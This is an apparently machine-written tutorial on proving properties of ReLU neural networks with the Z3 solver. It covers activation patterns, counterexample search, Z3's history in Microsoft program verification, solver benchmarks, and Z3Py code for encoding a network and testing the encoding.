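# Checking ReLU networks with the Z3 solver and its Python interface

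## Z3, ReLU networks and what it means to prove something about one

Z3 is a general-purpose logic solver from Microsoft Research. It takes a formula, meaning a set of conditions on some unknowns, and works out whether any values of the unknowns meet all the conditions at once. Program verifiers use it for their logical reasoning, and Z3Py is its Python interface. A ReLU unit turns a negative number into 0 and leaves any other number unchanged. The arithmetic in a neural network built from weighted sums and ReLU units is simple enough that the whole network can be written as one of these formulas. Z3 can then prove that the network has a stated property, or return an input for which the property fails.

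Each claim to be proved is about one network with its trained weights, and it covers every input in a continuous region, such as every pair of numbers between 0 and 1.

### Satisfiability, with and without arithmetic

Take two unknowns, p and q, each either true or false, and three conditions that must hold together:

```
p or q
not p
not q
```

No choice of values works, because the last two lines force both unknowns to be false, and then the first line fails. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable. Without the third line it is satisfiable, since setting p to false and q to true meets both remaining conditions. Logicians call such a choice of values a satisfying assignment. The example comes from Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021).

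An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver accepts the same "and", "or" and "not", but it also accepts statements about numbers in place of p and q. A "theory" is a set of rules for some kind of object. ReLU networks need only linear real arithmetic, whose formulas compare sums of real variables with constant coefficients. De Moura and Bjørner's tutorial *Z3* gives the example a + b > 3, a < 0 and b > 0, which a = −1 and b = 5 satisfy. If the last condition is changed to b < 2, the formula becomes unsatisfiable, because a negative number plus a number below 2 cannot exceed 3.

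True/false logic alone would miss this, because it would treat the three comparisons as unrelated unknowns that could all be true together. Only the rules of addition exclude that. Z3's default engine therefore pairs a search over the true/false structure with a separate arithmetic check. Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues describe this design in *Z3 Internals*.

In Z3Py the first version of the example takes a few lines:

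```python
from z3 import Reals, Solver
a, b = Reals('a b')
s = Solver()
s.add(a + b > 3, a < 0, b > 0)
print(s.check())    # sat
print(s.model())    # for instance [b = 5, a = -1]
```

`Reals` creates the unknowns, `add` puts conditions into the solver, and `check` runs the search. The package is called z3-solver. The newest release on the Z3 Theorem Prover Project's package page, *an efficient SMT solver library*, is 5.4.1.0, from 11 November 2026.

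`check` returns one of three results. `sat` means some assignment makes every condition true, and `model` returns one. (Here "model" is the logician's term for a satisfying assignment, not an AI model.) Z3 may return any assignment that works, so another version may well print different numbers. `unsat` means no such assignment exists. `unknown` means Z3 stopped before finding an answer, perhaps because it reached a time limit, and is not evidence for either `sat` or `unsat`.

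### A ReLU network, layer by layer

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers, with no loops. Write h₀ for the input vector x. Layer i has a matrix of weights Wᵢ and a vector of constants bᵢ, the biases, and it computes

```
zᵢ = Wᵢ hᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ        (weighted sums)
hᵢ = max(0, zᵢ)          (ReLU, applied to each entry)
```

Each row of Wᵢ belongs to one neuron. The neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by the weights in its row, adds up the products and its bias, and applies the ReLU to the total z. The last layer often omits the ReLU, so y = Wₙhₙ₋₁ + bₙ can be negative.

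Fixing the weights keeps the formula within linear real arithmetic, because a known weight times an unknown input is a linear term. If the weights were also unknown, the formula would contain products of unknowns, and Albarghouthi notes that formulas with polynomials are far harder to decide.

The example network in what follows has two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output:

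```
h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
y  = h1 + h2
```

All its biases are 0. At x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.2 the weighted sums are 0.5 and −0.5, the ReLUs turn them into 0.5 and 0, and y = 0.5. The output is always the distance between the two inputs, |x1 − x2|, so a solver's answers about the network are easy to check by hand.

### Activation patterns

A ReLU is active when its input z is positive or zero, and inactive when z is negative. An activation pattern is the list of which ReLUs in the network are active.

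When the activation pattern is fixed, every active ReLU outputs its input unchanged and every inactive one outputs 0. Each layer then computes a weighted sum plus a constant, which is an affine function. Composing affine functions gives another affine function, so for inputs with that pattern the whole network is a single affine function, y = Ax + c, however many layers it has.

The inputs that produce the pattern satisfy one inequality per hidden neuron, z ≥ 0 if the neuron is active and z < 0 if it is not. Once the pattern fixes the earlier ReLUs, z is an affine function of x, so each inequality cuts the input space along a flat boundary. The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex polyhedron, a region with flat sides and no dents. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves this for any depth. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise-linear.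 It is affine on each polyhedron, and the pieces meet without jumps because the two branches of a ReLU agree at z = 0.

Two neurons allow four patterns. In the example network they come out as follows.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs with this pattern | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x1 > x2 | x1 − x2 |
| inactive | active | x1 < x2 | x2 − x1 |
| active | active | x1 = x2 | 0 |
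| inactive | inactive | none | does not arise |

The last row is impossible because it would need both x1 < x2 and x2 < x1. The third row holds only on the diagonal of the input square, which has no area. Two neurons can split a plane into four full regions only if their boundary lines cross, as they do in an example in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020). Here both neurons have the same boundary line, x1 = x2.

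Authors differ on how to treat such thin cases. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, keep only the patterns that occur on full-dimensional regions, which would leave two for this network. Albarghouthi counts z = 0 as inactive. That would swap the last two rows of the table, so both ReLUs would be inactive on the diagonal and "both active" would be impossible. The output on the diagonal is 0 whether z = 0 counts as active or inactive.

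A proof has to cover the diagonal, x1 = x2, even though a geometric description can reasonably leave it out, because a property might hold everywhere else and fail there. The statement "y > 0 for every input" is false for the example network, and its only counterexamples are the inputs on the diagonal.

### Proof by searching for a violation

Z3's `check` tests whether some assignment satisfies a set of constraints, but a property of a network is a statement about all inputs. The property holds for every input exactly when no input violates it, so one gives Z3 constraints that describe a violation and has it search for an input that satisfies them.

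The property to prove is that if x lies in the region and y is the network's output at x, then y meets some condition. This implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the formula for Z3 contains the region, the network and the *negation* of the output condition. De Moura and Bjørner state the general rule that a formula is true under every interpretation if and only if its negation is unsatisfiable.

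Suppose the property is that the example network's output never exceeds 1. The formula is

```
0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,  0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
y  = h1 + h2
y  > 1
```

Z3 returns `unsat`, and the table of patterns is enough to confirm this by hand. Where x1 > x2, the output y is x1 − x2, which is at most 1 because x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least 0. This contradicts the last line. The same argument, with the inputs exchanged, covers x1 < x2. Where x1 = x2, y is 0. The property therefore holds at every point of the square.

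The argument covered infinitely many inputs with three small pieces of algebra. This works because a network has only finitely many activation patterns, and within each one the question is ordinary linear arithmetic. But each extra neuron can double the number of patterns, so the computation needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

It is easy to write y ≤ 1 in the last line instead of y > 1. Z3 would then return `sat` with an input whose output is at most 1, which shows only that at least one such input exists.

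For the tighter property y ≤ 0.99, the formula ends in y > 0.99, and Z3 returns `sat` with an input such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where y = 1. This input is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it.

### Why samples are not enough

The usual way to check a network is to run it on many inputs and look at the results. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) object in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the input space is effectively infinite, and a network that does well on a large sample may still go wrong elsewhere.

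The property y ≤ 0.99 puts a number on the problem. It fails only in two tiny triangles at opposite corners of the input square, which together make up one ten-thousandth of its area. A thousand inputs drawn uniformly at random would miss both triangles about nine times out of ten. The false property "y > 0" is worse still, since it fails only on a line, and random points almost never land on a line. (A regular grid of test points would hit the diagonal at once, but only a tester who already suspected the diagonal would have a reason to prefer one.)

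Samples can also suggest a pattern that isn't there. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, presents a network with two inputs and three ReLUs that computes the larger of its inputs exactly. He then changes the weights and lists three outputs: 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These are all close to the maximum, but at (−10, −10) all three ReLUs give 0 and only the final bias remains, so the output is 0.07 instead of −10. A Z3 query for any input with an error above 1 would return `sat` if the search region included this point.

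Testing can refute a property as surely as Z3 can, usually with much less computation, because one failing sample is enough. However, passing samples can't establish that a property holds throughout a continuous region, no matter how many there are.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Liu and colleagues call a solver complete if it never returns "unknown" and reports only genuine violations. They treat termination, finishing after finitely many steps, as a separate requirement.

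A verifier can be sound without being complete. One such verifier bounds each neuron separately, which takes little computation. In the example network, x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1, and so does h2. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2. This correctly proves that y never exceeds 2, but the method cannot prove that y never exceeds 1, although that is true, because it does not account for the fact that h1 and h2 are never positive together.

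Albarghouthi also applies the terms "sound" and "complete" to the formula that encodes the network. A sound formula includes everything the network can do, and a complete one includes only what the network can do. An unsound formula can lead Z3 to return `unsat` when a real violation exists, and an incomplete one can lead it to return `sat` with values that the network never produces.

A ReLU has two linear pieces, so a formula in linear real arithmetic can match it exactly and avoid both errors. Smooth activation functions have to be approximated. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, Albarghouthi encloses the graph in boxes. For any input between 0 and 1, for example, the formula allows any output between 0.5 and 0.73. Proofs made with such a formula still hold for the real network, but an apparent counterexample may be an artefact of the boxes.

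Bollig shows that, in principle, an algorithm can always decide whether a ReLU network has a given property, provided linear real arithmetic can express that property. He translates the network and the property into a formula of that arithmetic and proves that such formulas are decidable. The proof covers exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds its results. In exact arithmetic, the property is always either true or false, and an `unknown` from Z3 reflects a limit on time or memory.

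## Why program verification adopted Z3

Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner built Z3 at Microsoft Research to check software. Several program-analysis tools already relied on it when they introduced it to other researchers in 2008. In slides from Z3's early years, de Moura says "internal customers" drove its development, meaning the Microsoft teams that wrote those tools. The teams had a financial motive because a single security bulletin cost Microsoft between $600,000 and millions of dollars. Most attacks began with a malformed file or network packet, so a tool that found the bad input before an attacker did could quickly pay for itself.

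### From a program to a formula

The function below works out what a customer owes after a discount:

```c
int due(int price, int discount) {
    int d = price - discount;
    if (d < 0)
        d = 0;
    return d;
}
```

If the price and the discount are never negative (the precondition), the result should lie between 0 and the price (the postcondition). Checking this with Z3 requires turning the code into conditions on unknowns.

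The variable `d` can change its value, while an unknown in a formula has only one. Bjørner and de Moura (2014), in *Applications of SMT solvers to Program Verification*, describe the standard remedy, which is to give the variable a fresh name each time the program assigns to it. Here d0 is the value before the `if` and d1 the value after it. Each assignment becomes an equality, and the `if` becomes two implications, one for each branch:

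```
d0 = price − discount
if d0 < 0 then d1 = 0
if not (d0 < 0) then d1 = d0
```

The verification condition is the statement that the precondition and these three lines together imply the postcondition. As with a property of a network, one proves it by showing that its negation is unsatisfiable:

```python
from z3 import Ints, Solver, Implies, Not, Or
price, discount, d0, d1 = Ints('price discount d0 d1')
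s = Solver()
s.add(price >= 0, discount >= 0)         # precondition
s.add(d0 == price - discount)
s.add(Implies(d0 < 0, d1 == 0))
s.add(Implies(Not(d0 < 0), d1 == d0))
s.add(Or(d1 < 0, d1 > price))            # postcondition, negated
print(s.check())                         # unsat
```

The answer is easy to confirm by hand. If d0 is negative, d1 is 0, which is not below 0 or above a non-negative price. Otherwise d1 equals price − discount, which can exceed the price only if the discount is negative. Without the condition `discount >= 0`, Z3 returns `sat` with an assignment such as price = 0 and discount = −1, where the customer owes 1.

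The two implications mean that d1 = max(0, d0), so this `if` is a ReLU. The function is a one-neuron network with weights 1 and −1. In Z3, a network with thousands of neurons is equivalent to a long program with one such `if` per neuron.

Bjørner and de Moura note that the translation is straightforward only when the program's loops and recursion are bounded, because the tool has to write out every repetition. For other loops, someone must supply an invariant, a statement that holds each time round. De Moura and Bjørner's *Applications and Challenges in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* gives the example of a loop that starts with x = y = 0 and adds 1 to x and 2 to y as long as x < n. To prove that it ends with y = 2n, the solver checks that the invariant "y = 2x and x ≤ n" holds at the start (given n ≥ 0), that each pass preserves it, and that it gives y = 2n when the loop stops. A feedforward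 network has no loops, so it needs no invariants.

### What Microsoft's tools did with it

Pex and SAGE use Z3 to generate tests. They run a program on some input, record the outcome of every branch, and query Z3 for an input that follows the same path up to one branch and then takes the other side. De Moura's slides show Pex using three tests to cover three behaviours of a list whose constructor takes a capacity c. Pex starts with c = 0 and records that c is not negative and that c equals 0, so adding an item forces the list to grow. It then queries Z3 for a c that is neither negative nor 0 and gets 1. Finally, it queries Z3 for a negative c and gets −1, which triggers the constructor's error.

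SAGE applies the method to whole applications. In one demonstration, it tested a media parser, starting from a file of 100 zero bytes. The first generation of new files began with the letters RIFF, which mark a common media format. By the fifth generation, the file also contained "strh" and "vids", two more of the format's labels, and SAGE later produced a file that crashed the parser. Random changes to the zero bytes would almost never produce those labels. Bjørner and de Moura credit SAGE with most of the bugs that Microsoft's fuzz-testing infrastructure had identified.

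Checking drivers requires proofs as well as inputs. A faulty device driver can crash the whole operating system, and one typical fault is releasing a lock twice. Bjørner and de Moura give an example in which a loop takes a lock, handles a request, adds 1 to a counter, and repeats if the counter has changed. The counter can grow without limit, so a checker cannot try every state. But the lock depends only on whether the counter still equals its old value, so the checker can replace the counter with a variable, b, that is true when the two are equal and false otherwise. The solver works out how each statement changes b. For example, adding 1 to the counter when it equals its old value changes b from true to false. The resulting program has only a few states, and the tool searches all of them. Microsoft shipped a tool of this kind, Static Driver Verifier 2.0, with Windows 7, and de Moura and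 Bjørner report that it found hundreds of bugs in the company's own drivers.

Microsoft also added Z3 to PREfix, a tool that had analysed the company's C and C++ code since 1999 with a custom solver that modelled machine arithmetic only in part. In spring 2009 de Moura and Bjørner's team ran PREfix with Z3 over parts of the Windows 7 code and found integer overflows that the older solver could not find. In one case, a loop counted buffers and checked that the count was small enough to multiply safely by the buffer size, but it added 1 to the count after the check. If a buffer takes 16 bytes, a count of 268,435,455 passes the check and becomes 268,435,456. The product is then exactly 2³², which a 32-bit machine stores as 0, so the program allocates 0 bytes and later writes past the end of the allocation.

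Z3 found this overflow because it can treat numbers as 32-bit patterns. A proof that assumes integers of unlimited size would miss it, just as a proof about a network in exact real numbers can miss rounding errors.

Some tools go further and prove that code meets its specification. The programmer annotates each procedure with preconditions, postconditions and invariants, and the program Boogie turns the annotated code into verification conditions for Z3 to check. The Verifying C Compiler works this way, and researchers used it over several years to verify substantial portions of Hyper-V, a layer of about 100,000 lines of code that runs beneath operating systems. Dafny, a programming language with these annotations built in, also uses Boogie and Z3.

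### Checking access policies

In August 2026 Google released a framework that uses Z3 to check rules written in its Common Expression Language, which programmers use for policies such as who may deploy what. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives AI-written policies as the motive: an agent can fit a policy to the existing tests and still get other cases wrong. In one example, an agent simplifies a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production:

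```
original:   (is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)
rewritten:  is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

"And" binds more tightly than "or", so the rewritten rule allows port 443 everywhere. The checker looks for an input on which the two rules differ and finds `is_prod` false with port 443. A second example is a rule written as if every port were either at most 80 or above 1024, and the counterexample is port 81. If a possible violation depends on a custom function that the checker has no formula for, the checker returns "Inconclusive" to avoid reporting a false alarm as a bug.

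Amazon uses automated reasoning to determine who can access a customer's resources and whether a storage bucket is open to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). The new Greenlight service, in preview, checks each action of an AI agent against approved policies. Z3 is only one of the solvers Amazon uses. In 2022 the company's policy engine sent each query to several solvers at once, including two configurations of Z3, and used the first answer. cvc5, a rival solver, receives about a billion calls a day, according to the University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*.

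### Reasons for adopting it

Programs mix several kinds of data, and Z3 handles them in one formula. De Moura's slides illustrate this with two conditions:

```
b + 2 = c
f(read(write(a, b, 3), c − 2)) ≠ f(c − b + 1)
```

The term `write(a, b, 3)` is the array a with 3 stored at position b, and f is an unknown function. Arithmetic gives c − 2 = b, so the read returns the 3 just stored, and it also gives c − b + 1 = 3. The last line therefore requires f(3) to differ from f(3), which is impossible. To find this contradiction, a solver needs rules for arithmetic, arrays and functions at the same time. Z3 suited Microsoft's tools because it combines these theories, but other solvers do too. Yices2, cvc5 and SMTInterpol each solved at least 537 of 541 problems that mix linear arithmetic with unknown functions in SMT-COMP's *QF_UFLRA (Single Query Track)* (2025), part of the solvers' annual competition.

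Z3's programming interface mattered at least as much. Pex sends Z3 a huge number of small, similar formulas, and de Moura writes in his slides that a text interface is too inefficient for this. Through the library, Pex can add a condition, check the formula, remove the condition and try another, while Z3 reuses some of its earlier work. The early interfaces were for C, C++, .NET and OCaml, and a Python interface came later.

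Most of these tools depended on concrete counterexamples. Pex and SAGE need the satisfying assignment itself because it becomes the next test. Google's users get the port number that breaks their rule and can try it themselves.

SMT-LIB, a shared text format for SMT problems, made it easier to switch to Z3 or away from it. A tool that writes SMT-LIB can call any solver that reads it, and Amazon's mixture of solvers depends on this. A neural-network query written in Z3Py can also be passed to other solvers, because `s.to_smt2()` prints it in SMT-LIB. The initiative behind the format has kept a public collection of test problems since the early 2000s, according to *Exploring the SMT-LIB Benchmark Library* (2026).

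Z3's open-source licence came too late to explain its early uses. In 2010 Z3 was free only for non-commercial purposes, and the tools described above that used it then were Microsoft's own. Microsoft released the code under the permissive MIT licence in 2015, which let other companies build products on it. Z3's software award from the programming-languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery also came in 2015, years after Windows 7 had shipped with a tool that used it.

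### How it compares with rival solvers

A query about a ReLU network falls into the category that the SMT-COMP competition calls QF_LRA, which is linear real arithmetic without "for all" or "there exists". In the competition's *QF_LRA (Single Query Track)* (2024), five solvers attempted 595 problems from this category, and none gave a wrong answer. Z3 does not appear in the results, but they do include Z3-alpha, which is built on Z3 and searches for better ways to sequence its solving steps.

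| Solver | Solved within 20 minutes | Solved within 24 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSMT | 574 | 470 |
| cvc5 | 552 | 365 |
| Z3-alpha | 550 | 392 |
| Yices2 | 549 | 458 |
| SMTInterpol | 516 | 314 |

With a 20-minute limit, Z3-alpha performs about as well as cvc5 and Yices2. With a short limit it does much worse than Yices2, which matters to anyone running many small checks. SMT-COMP's *QF_LRA (Model Validation Track)* (2025), where solvers had to produce satisfying assignments for 497 problems, has no Z3 entry. OpenSMT produced them for 483 problems and Yices2 for 482.

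The most recent direct comparison that includes both plain Z3 and MathSAT is SMT-COMP's *QF_LRA (Application Track)* (2018). It used ten problems, each a long series of related queries. MathSAT scored 955, Yices2 912, SMTInterpol 822, CVC4 (the predecessor of cvc5) 750 and Z3 726. The sample is small and that version of Z3 is eight years old, but the results don't suggest that Z3 is the fastest choice for linear real arithmetic. Its Python interface and the amount of software already built around it are better reasons to start with it.

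### What carries over to neural networks

The translation, the search for a violation and the concrete counterexample all carry over fully to networks. An activation pattern corresponds closely to the path that one run of a program takes through its branches. Once the path is fixed, the formula is a list of conditions with no alternatives, and Bjørner and de Moura note that test generators mostly send the solver formulas of this kind. One bad path is enough to expose a bug, but to prove a property of a network, Z3 has to show that no activation pattern in the region allows a violation.

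Program verifiers also face many paths, but often most of the branches don't affect the property being checked. In the driver example, one true/false variable replaced a counter with unlimited values. A dense network, where each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, has no such shortcut. With 50 neurons per layer, whether a ReLU in the second layer is active depends on all 50 outputs of the first, and through them on every input to the network. Z3 can rarely ignore a neuron, which helps explain why it failed on networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

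The arithmetic is also harder for trained networks. According to de Moura's slides, most arithmetic conditions in software analysis compare the difference of two variables with a constant. For example, the statement `x := x + 1` becomes x1 − x0 ≤ 1 and x0 − x1 ≤ −1. A solver can treat such conditions as arrows in a graph and look for a cycle whose constants add up to a negative number, which is fast and well understood. The neurons of the example network also have this form, since each computes x1 − x2 or x2 − x1. But a trained neuron adds up dozens or hundreds of variables, each with its own weight, so the graph method no longer applies.

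Finally, a verifying compiler checks each procedure separately, using the annotations of the procedures it calls, so Z3 receives many small queries rather than one covering all 100,000 lines of Hyper-V. A trained network has no annotations between its layers, so the whole network has to go into a single formula unless someone finds a useful property of the intermediate values.

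## Translating a trained network into Z3Py

Translating a trained network into a Z3 formula takes five steps: exporting the weights, declaring a real variable for each input, writing out each layer's weighted sums, applying the ReLU to them, and comparing the finished formula with the network. The comparison is easy to skip, but Z3 cannot detect a mismatch between the formula and the network. A mistake in the export still gives a well-formed formula, and Z3's proofs will then apply to a different network from the one that was trained.

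### Exporting the weights

The Z3 code below takes a list with one pair (W, b) per layer, where each row of W holds the weights of one neuron. PyTorch stores dense layers in this order. Keras stores them the other way round, with one column per neuron, so its matrices need transposing:

```python
# Keras
ws = model.get_weights()                  # W1, b1, W2, b2, ...
layers = [(W.T, b) for W, b in zip(ws[0::2], ws[1::2])]

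# PyTorch, for a network built with nn.Sequential
layers = [(m.weight.detach().numpy(), m.bias.detach().numpy())
          for m in net if isinstance(m, torch.nn.Linear)]
```

Both versions assume that every layer with weights is dense and has biases. If a layer has as many neurons as inputs, its matrix is square and a forgotten transpose raises no error. With rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), for example, the input (1, 0) should give 1 and 3, but the transposed matrix gives 1 and 2.

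### Passing the exact value of a weight

Z3's real variables stand for mathematical real numbers, which Microsoft's *Arithmetic* guide warns against confusing with floating-point numbers. Every finite floating-point weight is also a fraction, so Z3 can represent it exactly, but Z3Py does not do this by default. Its `RealVal` function, which turns Python numbers into Z3 constants, calls `str` on the number and passes the text to Z3's library. A function in de Moura's *api_numeral.cpp* (2012) then builds an exact fraction from the digits in the text. The constant therefore equals the number Python prints, which is usually a shortened form of the stored value.

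The 32-bit number nearest to 0.1 is 13421773/134217728, or about 0.10000000149. There are three plausible ways to give it to Z3, with three different results:

```python
w = np.float32(0.1)
RealVal(w)                           # 1/10
RealVal(float(w))                    # 2500000037252903/25000000000000000
RealVal(str(Fraction(float(w))))     # 13421773/134217728
```

In the first line, Python prints the weight as 0.1, so Z3 receives one tenth. The second line converts the weight to 64 bits without loss, but Python then prints 0.10000000149011612, which differs from the stored value by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. Only the third line is exact, because `Fraction` applied to a float returns exactly the float's value, according to the documentation of Python's *fractions* module. Z3 then receives the text "13421773/134217728". The method `as_integer_ratio`, described in Python's *Floating-Point Arithmetic*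 tutorial, gives the same numerator and denominator.

The difference can change an answer. Take a network with one weight, y = wx, where w is the 32-bit 0.1 and x lies between 0 and 1. The property "y never exceeds 1/10" is false for the stored weight, because x = 1 gives about 0.10000000149. With the constant 1/10, Z3 returns `unsat` and so proves it. (The running network also rounds its own sums and products, which exact weights do nothing about.)

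Very small weights caused a worse problem in some older versions of Z3. Python prints 0.000001 as `1e-06`, which those versions rejected with a parser error, although they accepted 0.0001. One version read 0.00001 as 1 divided by 0 and crashed. De Moura's function now accepts the letter e, and writing weights as fractions also avoids the problem because a fraction's text contains no e.

Some people round the weights to two or three decimals to make the formula smaller. This is valid only if they also deploy the rounded network, because that is the network the proof covers.

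### Code for a dense network

```python
from fractions import Fraction
import numpy as np
from z3 import (And, If, Int, Or, Q, Real, RealVal, Reals,
                Solver, Sum, sat, unsat)

def exact(w):
    return RealVal(str(Fraction(float(w))))

def weighted_sum(row, h, bias):
    terms = [exact(w) * v for w, v in zip(row, h) if w != 0]
    return Sum(terms) + exact(bias)

def relu(z):
    return If(z >= 0, z, 0)

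def encode(layers, x, solver, name='n'):
    h = list(x)
    for i, (W, b) in enumerate(layers, start=1):
        assert W.shape == (len(b), len(h))
        new = []
        for j in range(len(b)):
            z = weighted_sum(W[j], h, b[j])
            v = Real(f'{name}_{i}_{j + 1}')
            solver.add(v == (z if i == len(layers) else relu(z)))
            new.append(v)
        h = new
    return h
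```

`encode` works through the layers in order. For each neuron it builds the weighted sum z, creates a variable such as `n_1_2` (layer 1, neuron 2), and adds the condition that the variable equals the ReLU of z. Z3's if-then-else expression, `If(c, p, q)`, equals p when c is true and q otherwise. The last layer has no ReLU, so its variables equal z. The function returns the output variables, and the caller can then add the region and the property to the same solver.

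The weights enter the formula as numbers, which keeps every term linear. Declaring them as `Real` variables and setting each equal to its value would give an equivalent formula, but Z3 would have to substitute the values before it could treat the formula as linear.

The `name` argument keeps the variables of two networks separate when a query contains both, for instance a large network and a smaller replacement. Two Z3Py variables with the same name and type are the same variable. If both networks used the prefix `n`, each neuron in one would have to equal the neuron with the same name in the other, and Z3 would find no disagreement between the networks even if they differed on most inputs.

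On the example network, the code gives the answers worked out by hand earlier:

```python
layers = [(np.array([[1, -1], [-1, 1]]), np.array([0, 0])),
          (np.array([[1, 1]]), np.array([0]))]
x = Reals('x1 x2')
s = Solver()
y = encode(layers, x, s)
s.add([And(v >= 0, v <= 1) for v in x])

s.push()
s.add(y[0] > 1)
print(s.check())              # unsat: y never exceeds 1
s.pop()

s.add(y[0] > Q(99, 100))
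print(s.check())              # sat: y can exceed 0.99
print(s.model())              # for instance x1 = 1, x2 = 0, n_1_1 = 1, ...
```

`push` saves the current list of conditions and `pop` restores it, so y > 1 does not apply to the second question. `Q(99, 100)` is the exact fraction 99/100.

### Testing the translation

The test fixes the inputs at random values, solves for the outputs, and compares them with what the real network computes.

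```python
def test_translation(layers, network, low, high, trials=100, tol=1e-4):
    n = layers[0][0].shape[1]
    x = [Real(f'x{k + 1}') for k in range(n)]
    s = Solver()
    y = encode(layers, x, s)
    rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
    for _ in range(trials):
        point = rng.uniform(low, high, n).astype(np.float32)
        s.push()
        s.add([v == exact(p) for v, p in zip(x, point)])
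        assert s.check() == sat, point
        m = s.model()
        values = [m.eval(v, model_completion=True) for v in y]
        output = [float(v.as_fraction()) for v in values]
        assert np.allclose(output, network(point), atol=tol), point
        s.add(Or([v != val for v, val in zip(y, values)]))
        assert s.check() == unsat, point
        s.pop()

test_translation(layers, lambda p: [abs(p[0] - p[1])], 0, 1)
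```

The argument `network` should be the framework's own network, because a NumPy copy written by the translation's author may well contain the same mistakes as the translation. For Keras, `network` is `lambda p: model.predict(p[None], verbose=0)[0]`. The example network has no framework version, so the last line compares it with |x1 − x2|.

Each trial checks three things. If the first `check` returns `unsat`, the formula excludes an input that the network can process, and any proof from it is worthless. If the outputs differ by more than the tolerance, the formula describes a different network. The tolerance allows for rounding, since a 32-bit network carries only about seven significant digits. When outputs are near 1, a gap of 10⁻⁷ can be put down to rounding, but a gap of 0.3 is a bug. The last `check` requires some output to differ from the value just found, and it should return `unsat`.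 Without this check, a formula that permits several outputs for one input could pass because Z3 happened to return the right one.

`as_fraction` turns Z3's answer into a Python fraction. Z3's *RatNumRef Class Reference* also lists `as_decimal`, which is handier for printing. It shows 1/3 to three places as `0.333?`, where the question mark means more digits follow.

The example network is a poor test of the translation code. Its first weight matrix is symmetric, so a missing transpose changes nothing. All its biases are 0, so leaving them out changes nothing. Its output is never negative, so an extra ReLU on the last layer changes nothing either. A network with random weights, non-zero biases and layers of different sizes exposes all three mistakes.

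Random points also miss faults that occur only where some z is exactly 0, for the same reason that random samples missed the diagonal. A few hand-picked points such as (0.5, 0.5) cover this case. Drawing inputs from a range wider than the region of interest also helps, because it gives each neuron more chances to become active. A neuron that is inactive at every test point outputs 0 even if some of its weights are wrong.

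### Other ways to write a ReLU

Every encoding has to allow exactly one h for each z, namely max(0, z). The if-then-else does so in one line:

```python
h == If(z >= 0, z, 0)
```

A disjunction spells out the two linear pieces:

```python
Or(And(z >= 0, h == z),
   And(z < 0,  h == 0))
```

These two have the same meaning. Bollig uses the disjunction to prove that every ReLU network translates into linear real arithmetic, but assigns z = 0 to the inactive piece. Either piece or both can include z = 0, because both give h = 0 there. Leaving it out of both is a serious error. With `z > 0` in one line and `z < 0` in the other, the formula silently excludes every input where some neuron's sum is 0. In the example network, those inputs form the diagonal, which contains the only counterexamples to "y > 0 for every input". Z3 would return `unsat`, wrongly confirming that property, and a test at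 random points would not reveal why.

Either form leaves Z3 to choose a linear piece for each neuron. Katz, Barrett and colleagues report in *Reluplex* (2017) that the number of cases does grow exponentially in practice, and that the method therefore suits only very small networks. Their program avoids many of the case splits by handling ReLUs as a separate kind of constraint.

It is possible to write a ReLU with no choice at all:

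```
h ≥ 0,   h ≥ z,   h·(h − z) = 0
```

The product h·(h − z) is 0 only if h = 0 or h = z, and the inequalities rule out the wrong one. *SMT and MILP Solvers for Verification* presents this encoding and notes that it is exact. However, the product multiplies two unknowns, so the formula is no longer linear. The solver must still choose between the two pieces of the ReLU, and it now has to do so in nonlinear arithmetic, which is harder.

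#### Big-M

Mixed-integer solvers, which optimise over linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, have no "or". For them the usual encoding adds a variable a, equal to 0 or 1, and a constant M:

```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ z + M(1 − a)
h ≤ M·a
```

When a = 1, the third line becomes h ≤ z, which together with the second forces h = z. When a = 0, the fourth line becomes h ≤ 0, which together with the first forces h = 0. So a records whether the ReLU is active. The remaining line that contains M, h ≤ M when a = 1 and h ≤ z + M when a = 0, should have no effect, so M must be large enough that z always lies between −M and M.

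In Z3Py, a is an integer variable:

```python
def relu_big_m(z, h, a, M):           # a = Int('a1'), for example
    M = RealVal(M)
    return And(a >= 0, a <= 1, h >= 0, h >= z,
               h <= z + M * (1 - a), h <= M * a)
```

In the example network both weighted sums range from −1 to 1, so M must be at least 1. Suppose M is 0.5 instead. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 the first neuron has z = 1, so h must be at least 1. But a = 1 requires h ≤ 0.5 and a = 0 requires h ≤ 0, so no value of h works and the formula excludes this input. It also excludes every other input where x1 and x2 differ by more than 0.5, which is a quarter of the square. Z3 would then appear to prove that y never exceeds 0.5, although the true maximum is 1. The translation test catches this quickly, because the first `check` returns `unsat` for about one random point in four.

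A needlessly large M keeps the formula correct but makes it less useful to a solver. Solvers for whole-number variables usually begin with an easier problem in which a can be any number between 0 and 1. If that problem already rules out a violation, they need not try a = 0 and a = 1 separately. In the easier problem, the last two inequalities let h reach (z + M)/2. The example network's sums are z and −z, so its output can reach (z + M)/2 + (−z + M)/2 = M.

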